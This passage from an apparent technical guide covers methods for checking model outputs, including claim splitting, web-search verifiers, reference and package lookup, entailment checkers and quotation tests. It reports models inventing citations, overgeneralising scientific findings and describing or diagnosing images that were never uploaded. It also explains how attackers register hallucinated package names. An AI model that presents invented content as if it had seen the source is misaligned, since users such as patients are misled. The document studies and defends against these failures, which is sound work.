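4. Have a judge model decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) contains the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Adding "He was born in 1791" makes a short biography with five claims. Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, and he was born in 1791, but he was English and was not a food critic. Three of the five claims are correct, so the precision is 60%.

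The checker has to rewrite "He was born in 1791" as "Charles Babbage was born in 1791", because a search for the original sentence could return anyone born that year. FActScore had no such rewriting step, and Song and colleagues found that it left pronouns in claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game."

Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a biography that stated only Babbage's birth year would score 100%. VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, therefore also calculates recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. *K* is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to similar prompts. VeriScore then combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If *K* is 5, the full biography has a precision, recall and combined score of 0.6. The one-claim version has a precision of 1 and a recall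 of 0.2, for a combined score of 0.33.

### The same text with three different scores

The score also depends on where the checker divides the sentences. The table shows three ways to split the Babbage biography.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French mathematician"; "philosopher and food critic"; "born in 1791" | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Each of the five facts separately | 5 | 3 | 60% |
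| The same five, plus "was a person" and "was born" | 7 | 5 | 71% |

The coarse split obscures two true facts by grouping them with false ones, and the over-fine split inflates the score with trivial claims. Both problems occur in practice. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

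Wanner and colleagues applied several methods of splitting text into claims to the same machine-written biographies. The average number of claims supported by the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, depending on the method, and the FActScores changed too. A splitter can also add a claim that the text never made, such as "Charles Babbage was a dancer", which the checker would then count as an error in the biography.

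Some sentences lose their main point when they are split into short facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for clear misconduct, not political disagreements. Splitting it loses the connection between the impeachment and the precedent. VeriScore therefore extracts claims that each describe a single event or state, including the details of time and place that identify it. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. Three human raters compared claim lists and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

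VeriScore can still split the same answer into different claims from one run to the next. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same answers twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They also found that changing which models supplied the median *K* could shift an unchanged answer's combined score by more than 0.1.

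### When a search finds nothing

A claim can fail the check because evidence contradicts it or because the search found no evidence either way. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. VeriScore merges the contradicted and unsettled claims into one "unsupported" category. In this sample, the evidence contradicted about 6% of the claims in that category.

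If the hospital programme had never published anything online, "Dr Helen Marsh led the programme" would get the same label as "the programme ran at nine hospitals", even though Marsh is invented and the number of hospitals is correct.

Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore's labels were right. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. They agreed on only 78% of the claims, so some of these labels are a matter of judgement. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a system deleted every rejected claim, about 35 of every 100 claims it deleted would therefore be supported.

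The results also depend on which record is used. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Min and colleagues had a similar problem with a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Their annotators marked it as unsupported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentioned the other.

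Checkers also differ in how they combine verdicts on claims into a verdict on a sentence. *DeepFact* (2026) calls a sentence contradictory if any claim in it is contradictory, inconclusive if none is contradictory but at least one is inconclusive, and supported if every claim is supported. It then counts inconclusive sentences as unsupported, so a true sentence fails if the search misses the evidence for even one claim. If a search finds evidence for each true claim 90% of the time, independently, a true sentence with four claims passes only about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

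These scores also give credit for true claims that don't address the question. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions.

### Searching less and splitting less

Checking every claim separately is slow, and searches for related claims often return the same web pages. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is designed to speed up VeriScore by searching sentence by sentence and using one trained model to extract and judge all the claims together.

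EAVer (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) is a checker that also learns when to search. It is trained to group claims about the same entity and rate its confidence in each one. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the evidence and uses that to judge all the claims in the group. All five Babbage claims could therefore share one search.

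The table compares EAVer with earlier checkers and with Claude Opus 4.8 without search. The error rates and overall scores come from a human-labelled test. The overall score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
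| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude without any search scored higher overall than every older method, so a strong model with broad knowledge can outperform a weaker one with a search engine. The comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues graded each checker only on claims that matched the annotators' list, and the checkers found different numbers of those. EAVer also runs fewer searches, so if the model is confident about a false claim, it may never search for the page that would correct it.

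*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks most sentences whole. The software draws a graph of each sentence, joining any two entities that the sentence links by a checkable fact. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, a judge model checks the whole sentence against the search results. Otherwise, it checks each link separately. If the evidence contradicts any link, the sentence fails. If the evidence leaves some links unsettled, the software writes a narrower claim about them and searches again. This second search should help with true claims that failed only because the first query was too broad.

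### Looking up a reference

Academic references are easier to check than biographies because databases list most published papers. The main ones are Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers called DOIs, and two free indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A reference checker splits the citation into fields such as title, authors, journal and year, then searches a database for the closest match and scores how closely the two agree.

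CheckIfExist, a free web tool, shows the procedure in detail. According to Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, it first asks Crossref for the three closest records and turns to Semantic Scholar if Crossref returns none. It compares titles using

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer title),

where an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one character. For authors, it calculates the share of the real paper's family names that appear in the citation. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100, or any field looks wrong, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists from all three.

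When the title matches well but the authors don't, CheckIfExist calculates its confidence as

title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score).

A citation with a real title but entirely false authors therefore scores 100 − 50 = 50. The tool then subtracts more points for other problems, such as a deduction for each author who appears to be invented.

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) takes a simpler approach so that it can run offline on a laptop and reviewers can check confidential manuscripts without uploading them. The tool extracts the references from a PDF and compares their titles with three databases, mostly of computing and science papers. It flags any title whose closest match has a similarity below 0.9. On the slowest computer the developers tried, it took at most 35 seconds per paper.

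Allowing for small differences prevents false alarms over typing errors, but it also lets some altered titles through. Changing "increase" to "decrease" replaces only two letters, so a 60-character title would still have a similarity of 0.97, although its meaning would be reversed. A title check also can't detect false authors.

### Between a real reference and an invented one

Many faulty references are partly real. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors into those in the title, those in the author list and those in other details such as the journal, year or DOI. An error in one field doesn't prove that the reference was invented. Abbonato cites studies from long before chatbots in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy.

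The reference checker on AtomGPT, a website of scientific AI tools, has three grades for these cases. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, give its formula as

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal,

with each field scored from 0 to 100. The tool labels a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The table applies the formula to some illustrative cases.

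| Reference | Title | Authors | Journal | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper with the wrong year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Verified |
| Real title and journal, false authors | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | Partial |
| Real title, false authors and journal | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Partial |
| Invented title, false authors and journal | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Likely hallucinated |
| Slightly altered title, no authors or journal given | 90 | – | – | 90 | Verified |

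The wrong year makes no difference because the formula leaves the year out. The last row passes because the tool fills in missing fields with the title's score. This avoids penalising a real reference that is incomplete, but an invented one can also score better if it contains fewer details.

A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a published conference paper that cited a nonexistent 2022 article, "AI for language learning", with a journal, volume and page numbers. The link in the reference led to a real paper about a language model called Canine. A checker that only tested whether the link worked would have accepted the reference. To catch it, the checker has to compare the title and authors in the citation with those of the linked paper.

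### What reference checkers catch and miss

Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker on 100 invented references that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The checker labelled 66 of them as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial, but verified the other 6. Author names were the most useful clue. The author score averaged 3.5 for the references labelled likely hallucinated and 60.4 for those verified. Titles were less helpful because the invented ones often closely resembled real ones. The test included no real references, so it didn't measure how often the checker wrongly flags them.

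CiteAudit provides that missing measurement. Shi and colleagues built one test set by altering real references and another from references in actual papers. They compared several language models and GPTZero's checker with their own system, which searches the web and then checks scholarly databases for any references still unresolved. The table shows the share of faulty references each one caught, followed by the share of correct references it wrongly flagged.

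| Checker | Altered references: caught / false alarms | Errors from actual papers: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% / 4% | 95% / 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 0% | 78% / 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% / 17% | 72% / 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 94% | 75% / 26% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the altered references are a good substitute for naturally occurring errors, partly because GPTZero caught the same share in both sets. The false alarms are evidence against this, because GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the first set but nearly half in the second. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, but a checker's results on artificial errors may still be a poor predictor of its performance on real reference lists.

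In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, bad DOIs and papers that don't exist.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
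| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged correct references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. It was designed for papers in one conference's format, which may explain the poor result. The sample was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document.

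Badalova and Mayr trace the failures to several causes. The tools often garble references when extracting them from a PDF, and some are sensitive to the format of the bibliography file. No database covers everything, so a real book chapter or a paper in a regional journal may look invented. Databases also limit how many queries a tool can make, and some tools depend on other software that users have to set up correctly.

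Because invented references are rare, even CiteAudit's own system would raise mostly false alarms. Recent estimates for the preprint site arXiv are close to 39 invented references per 10,000. At the rates the system achieved on actual papers, it would catch about 37 of those 39 and wrongly flag about 510 correct references.

### Court cases and software packages

The same procedure works for court cases. A US citation usually gives the case name, a volume, a series of law reports and a page. For example, *Roe v. Wade* starts at 410 U.S. 113. A checker can look up the page and confirm that the named case begins there, since a valid citation may belong to a different case, as with a DOI. The checker still has to read the decision to confirm that the court said what a lawyer claims it said.

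Even large law firms have submitted invented cases to courts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 New York Times report that Sullivan & Cromwell, a top law firm, attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. Answers from specialised legal products also need checking. Neralla and colleagues cite research that found invented cases in legal search tools whose makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

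Software packages are ready-made code that programmers download from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model's code calls for a package that doesn't exist, a registry lookup will reveal it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier. About 20% of the packages the code called for did not exist, and there were 205,474 different invented names. They also reran prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each, and 43% of the invented names came back every time.

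This repetition creates a security risk, because almost anyone can register a package. An attacker can find a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it. The name then passes the existence check, and a programmer who trusts that check installs the attacker's software. A safer check would also consider when the package appeared, who maintains it and how many people use it, or accept only packages from an approved list.

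### What audits of the literature found

Researchers have also looked up references to estimate how many invented citations appear in research papers. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three mainly host preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, while PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles.

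The researchers' software first searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and the software tried again with corrected titles. That left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some real references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues measured the share that went unmatched before chatbots came into wide use, when it was roughly stable, and attributed only the later increase to AI. If 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, the method would estimate 400 invented references per 100,000 in 2025, but it couldn't identify which of the 1,400 unmatched references were invented.

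By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, compared with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. Most of that total comes from PubMed Central, of which they examined a 10% sample.

Several patterns support their view that AI caused most of the increase. Invented references were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with more of those signs. They were usually scattered among real references instead of filling whole bibliographies, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all. However, part of the increase could be because databases had less time to index the newest works that authors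 cited in 2025, although the Google Scholar search should have found many of these.

In other ways the estimate is probably too low. The method detects only titles that don't exist, so it misses real titles with invented authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference can pass as real once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them.

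An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references in biomedical papers than Zhao and colleagues estimate. Badalova and Mayr report that the audit identified 4,046 in PubMed Central's open-access articles between January 2023 and February 2026, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number and counted individual references that failed several tests, so it would miss an invented reference with no identifier. Both audits found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with at least one invented reference grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

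Peer review doesn't catch most invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the invented ones remained in the published versions. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. According to Neralla and colleagues, each of those references had passed three to five expert reviewers.

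Sakai and colleagues audited 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three major language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers, which they then checked by hand. Only 295 papers contained an invented reference, so nine in ten of the flagged papers were false alarms. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Several flags were much stronger evidence than one, since 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

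Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during their final checks.

### Why audits can't rank models

Published papers rarely record whether a model suggested a reference, or which model it was. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may copy a false reference from Google Scholar, reference-management software or another paper. The *Lancet* audit also lists deliberate fraud and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes.

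Even if every author named the model they used, the audits would not show how often each model invents references. They count the invented references that reached a paper, but not how many references the model suggested or how many false ones the author removed. Suppose one model suggests a million references and invents 1% of them, while another suggests 10,000 and invents 20%. If authors remove none of the invented references, the first model will contribute 10,000 and the second 2,000, although the second is far less reliable.

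To measure how often a model gives false references on its own, researchers have to ask it for references and look up every one. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments of this kind from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were false, depending on the model, the subject and the prompt. No author corrected the models' references in these experiments, and newer models that search for papers before citing them may do much better.

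## Checking an answer against the text it was given

A checker looks for distortions by comparing the answer with the source, so it doesn't need to search outside records. It must distinguish rewording that keeps the source's meaning from small changes in wording that alter it.

### Comparing two texts sentence by sentence

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *SummaC*, set out a procedure that many later checkers built on. Software could already label a pair of sentences as entailed, neutral or contradicted, but it did badly on a whole article and a whole summary at once. SummaC gives it small pieces instead:

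1. Cut the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Pair each summary sentence with every source sentence.
3. For each pair, estimate the probabilities that the source sentence entails the summary sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
4. For each summary sentence, keep the highest entailment probability from any of its pairs.
5. Average these values over the summary.

The hospital source has two sentences, so a summary of three sentences makes six pairs. The table shows illustrative results.

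| Summary sentence | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "The programme ran at nine hospitals." | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "Readmissions fell from 18% to 13%." | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| "Dr Helen Marsh led the programme." | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The average entailment is (0.97 + 0.04 + 0.03) / 3, or about 0.35, so the summary fails. An average can also hide an error. If the 13% sentence appeared alongside nine correct ones, each scoring 0.97, the average would be 0.88. A system that needs to find the error should therefore check each sentence's score.

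The distortion and the invention both score close to zero on entailment. The contradiction column distinguishes them, because the source conflicts with the 13% figure but neither supports nor contradicts the detail about Dr Marsh. Contradiction scores are less reliable for a long source, where a passage about another year or another group of hospitals may appear to conflict with a correct sentence.

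Comparing single sentences also fails when the support for a claim is spread across several sentences. For example, "Readmissions at the nine hospitals fell by three percentage points" follows only from the source's two sentences taken together. SummaC's best version had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% in 2022, averaged over six collections of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of faithful summaries that a checker labels correctly and the percentage of unfaithful ones it labels correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

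### Small checkers trained on synthetic errors

Later checkers compare a claim with a longer passage and are trained on errors deliberately generated with other models. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used a large model to write documents in which a claim's support was spread over several sentences. Removing one of those sentences left the claim unsupported. In the hospital text, deleting the sentence with the readmission figures leaves "fell by three points" unsupported, although the rest still describes the right programme. A checker trained on such pairs has to look for every part of the support rather than general resemblance.

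In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter checker that also explains its verdicts. A claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. It fails if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it or can't be verified from it. "Fell to 13%" and "Dr Helen Marsh" therefore get the same label, and a user has to read the explanation to tell which kind of error each is.

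The training began with about 52,000 public examples. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote an explanation and a verdict for each, and the researchers applied three filters:

- They dropped an example if DeepSeek's verdict disagreed with the existing label.
- They dropped it if the explanation didn't make Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were about to train, more confident of the right label.
- They grouped similar examples, took the most central one from each group, and kept a new example only if seeing it helped Llama with at least half of these.

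The researchers fine-tuned the checker on the roughly 28,000 examples that remained after filtering, then trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. The checker earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if an untrained Llama model reached the correct verdict after reading its explanation. Filtering mattered more than the number of examples, since the same procedure scored 86.4 with filtering and 81.2 without it.

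The table compares checkers on 12 tasks, including summaries, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents. The costs are for 1,200 checks, and the FaithLens figure assumes a rented processor at $0.80 an hour.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Macro-F1 (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 | – |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 | – |
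| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 | – |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| o3 as judge | – | – | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | – | – | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning, as judge | – | – | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | – | – | 86.1 | $15.30 |

Checking an answer with ten claims would cost about 13 cents with GPT-5.2 as the judge and less than a tenth of a cent with FaithLens. That difference determines whether a company can afford to check every answer or only a sample.

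FaithLens's 0.3-point lead in accuracy is much less secure. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 tasks and tied on one. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because GPT-5.2 did poorly on two tasks, one using very short news summaries and the other using meeting transcripts. Errors in the test labels could also outweigh so small a gap. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the tests because an earlier audit had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Stronger general models have since appeared.

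Splitting claims into smaller facts strongly affects scores in checks against the web, but it made little difference here. When GPT-4.1 split the claims first, FaithLens's score rose from 86.4 to 86.6, and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9. A checker that reads the document and the claim together can apparently handle several facts at once, which saves a step and avoids the errors a splitter can introduce.

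FaithLens's explanations call for more caution. Training can reward an explanation for stating the verdict clearly, even if its reasoning is thin. When people compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's, they found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, though slightly harder to read. A separate evaluation, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, covered only explanations of correct verdicts, so it doesn't show how convincing FaithLens sounds when it wrongly rejects a true sentence.

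### Marking the words that are wrong

A detector that marks the exact words that are wrong shows an editor what to change, which a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, built a collection for training such detectors. Annotators read nearly 18,000 answers that models had written from supplied documents or data, and marked the wrong words. For each marked span, they recorded whether it conflicted with the source or added something the source didn't support, and how obvious the error was. The models had made these errors without researchers inserting them.

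LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is trained on these marks. It processes the source, question and answer together, estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported, and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. If the second figure in "Readmissions fell from 18% to 13%" is the only unsupported part, it should mark only "13%". The detector is small enough to check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

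Marking the faulty words in an answer is much harder than deciding whether the answer contains an error. LettuceDetect's larger version had an F1 score of 79.2% for detecting faulty answers but only 58.9% for marking the faulty words. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Part of the gap may come from disagreement over where an error begins. If an annotator marked "13%" and the detector marked "fell from 18% to 13%", the detector would be scored as partly wrong even though it had found the error.

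Xu and colleagues' detector, HAD, marks the incorrect span, names the type of error and writes a correction. To create its training data, they had GPT-4o insert errors into correct outputs and then check that each error met the definition. On their own test, the 14-billion-parameter version correctly classified 89.1% of outputs as faulty or sound. Its F1, based on word overlap with the reference, was 76.0% for marking the span and 78.0% for the correction.

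A correction can match nearly every word of the reference sentence and still be useless, for example if HAD changes an incorrect 13% to 14% and the new figure is also wrong. For dates, doses and percentages, a better test would require the corrected value to be exactly right.

The automatic filter also let through many unsuitable synthetic errors. When two people checked a sample that had passed it, only 66.4% met all the requirements. The researchers repaired or removed the others before using the sample as a test, but they relied on the filter alone for the training examples.

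One of HAD's categories covers details that an output leaves out when the task requires a complete account. A checker that tests only what an answer states can't catch these omissions. If a source reports that readmissions fell but deaths rose, a summary that mentions only the fall in readmissions passes an entailment test but misleads the reader. To detect the omission, the checker has to list the important points in the source and look for each one in the answer.

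### Reading the model's attention to the source

Some detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang and colleagues used a "lookback ratio", the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier text. If the model writes "13%" while giving little attention to the source sentence that contains "15%", it may be relying on patterns learned in training instead of the source.

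With Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, a classifier using this ratio labelled news summaries correctly 83% of the time and caught 77% of the unfaithful ones. When the researchers combined all their internal measures, accuracy was 85% if they read the measures in overlapping windows of four tokens, but 52% if they pooled every token in the answer. Pooling probably dilutes the signal from the few tokens that contain the error.

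The signal didn't transfer well between datasets. A lookback classifier trained on news summaries was right only 54% of the time on HaluEval, a test made up largely of factual questions, and one trained on HaluEval was right 57% of the time on the summaries. The paper also reports transfer results for a second model, Vicuna-7B, but they match the Llama results to the last digit and conflict with Vicuna's scores elsewhere in the paper. They are probably a copying error, which leaves only the results from one old model to support the finding. Computing the ratio also took about 36 times as long per token as reading the model's last layer.

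A text-based checker has a practical advantage over these methods, because it works on answers from any model, including commercial ones.

### Numbers, units and quotations

General checkers judge meaning as a whole, so they can miss a change of one digit. A dedicated number check records each figure in the source with its value, its unit and what it measures, then does the same for the summary and compares the records. The hospital text gives 9 hospitals, 412 patients, and readmissions of 18% before and 15% after. A summary that says readmissions "fell from 15% to 18%" fails the check because it swaps the before and after values.

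Some correct figures in an answer are calculated from the source. If the source gives a fall from 18% to 15%, an answer can correctly call it a fall of three percentage points, or of about 17% relative to the earlier level. "Fell by 3%" would distort the source, because a 3% fall from 18% would end at about 17.5%. Ordinary code can do this arithmetic more reliably than a judge model.

A check that accepts numbers calculated from the source has to restrict which figures it combines. A source with 50 figures contains 1,225 pairs, and each pair gives a difference and a ratio, so almost any small number in a summary will match one of them by chance. Allowing calculations only between figures that measure the same thing removes most of these matches. How much rounding the check should allow depends on how the number will be used. "About 400 patients" is a fair way to report 412, but a medicine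 dose should never be rounded without saying so.

Quotations allow the strictest test, because every word inside quotation marks should appear in the source. Checking software first removes harmless differences, such as line breaks or curly versus straight quotation marks, then searches the source for the exact string. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, each part has to appear in the source, in the same order. The test takes a fraction of a second and needs no language model.

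Comparing quotations with the source text would catch many that have been altered. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four AI assistants. Of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. Newer models have since replaced those assistants, but the check takes so little computation that it can be run on every quotation.

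A quotation can match the source exactly and still mislead. If a source reads "It would be wrong to say the programme reduced readmissions", a summary could quote "the programme reduced readmissions" and pass an exact-match check. It could also attribute the words to the wrong speaker. After finding the string, a checker needs to read the surrounding sentences to confirm who said it and what they meant.

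### Negation, lost qualifiers and wider claims

"Readmissions fell" and "readmissions did not fall" share most of their words, so a checker that relies on similarity may accept either. Testing both the claim and its opposite can expose this flaw. If the checker accepts both, its verdict is unreliable, and a person or a stronger model should check the sentence.

Reports of missing evidence need particular care. "The study found no evidence that the programme reduced deaths" doesn't entail "the programme does not reduce deaths", because the study may have been too small to tell. Testing the opposite claim helps here too, since the source supports neither "it reduces deaths" nor "it does not", and a good checker should mark both as unsupported.

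A summary can also leave out the words that limit a finding. For example, the source may report that readmissions fell "among patients over 80", while the summary reports only that they fell. The summary doesn't contradict the source, and an entailment check can miss the error too, because a claim usually counts as entailed if a reader would infer from the source that it is most likely true, and many readers would. A stricter check finds the source sentence that best supports the claim, lists its limits (who, where, when and how certain) and flags any that the summary dropped. It will also flag harmless omissions, so someone has to decide which limits matter.

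Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured this kind of widening in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They had ten models summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, then checked 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A summary could broaden a conclusion by dropping a limit on who the finding covered, changing a past-tense result ("the treatment was effective") to a general truth ("the treatment is effective"), or turning a finding into a recommendation.

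DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries by human experts. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 10% of the experts' summaries contained one, for instance, about 35% of the models' summaries would. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this test, but all the models tested have since been replaced by later ones.

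Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them about twice as likely to overgeneralise as simply asking for a summary. Relying on an instruction such as "be accurate" without measuring its effect is therefore risky. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend prompts that require past-tense reporting, which directly addresses the shift to the present tense. Software can also check verb tense, but the present tense is normal in some scientific writing, so not every flagged sentence will be misleading.

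### A real citation for the wrong claim

An answer can cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support. Suppose a model is given two hospital reports, one on readmissions and one on staffing, and cites the staffing report for the fall in readmissions from 18% to 15%. The claim is true, so a checker that searches both reports together will find support for it and miss the wrong citation. To catch the error, the checker has to compare the claim with the cited report alone.

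Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this into two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations whose passage either supports the statement by itself or is needed because the other cited passages are not enough without it. They used an entailment model to check for support. On one set of open-ended questions, even the best models they tested left about half of their statements without complete support.

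Both scores matter because a model could raise its recall by citing every document after every sentence, which would lower its precision. The test also depends on having the right text. A checker given only a paper's abstract may reject a claim that the full paper supports.

### Sources that never arrived

When a user asks about a file or image that failed to upload, models often answer anyway. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MIRAGE* with Phantom-0, a set of questions about images in 20 categories, with every image removed. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing.

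The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in image tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Some answers included number plates and expiry dates.

In medicine, the invented images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of image without supplying the image, repeating each question 200 times. "Normal" and refusals were common, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

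A model can answer questions about an image correctly without using the image. On six standard tests, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing, so a model that got 80% right with images would still get roughly 60% right without them. A small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays beat every leading model in the comparison without seeing any X-ray, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Models can evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

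A tester can check whether a model relied on a source, whether text or image, by removing it, asking the same question again and comparing the answers. If the answer barely changes, the model probably didn't rely on the source. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers, then tests whether a probe can recover the label from the model's activations. The label is only a proxy, since a model can read an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without seeing it.

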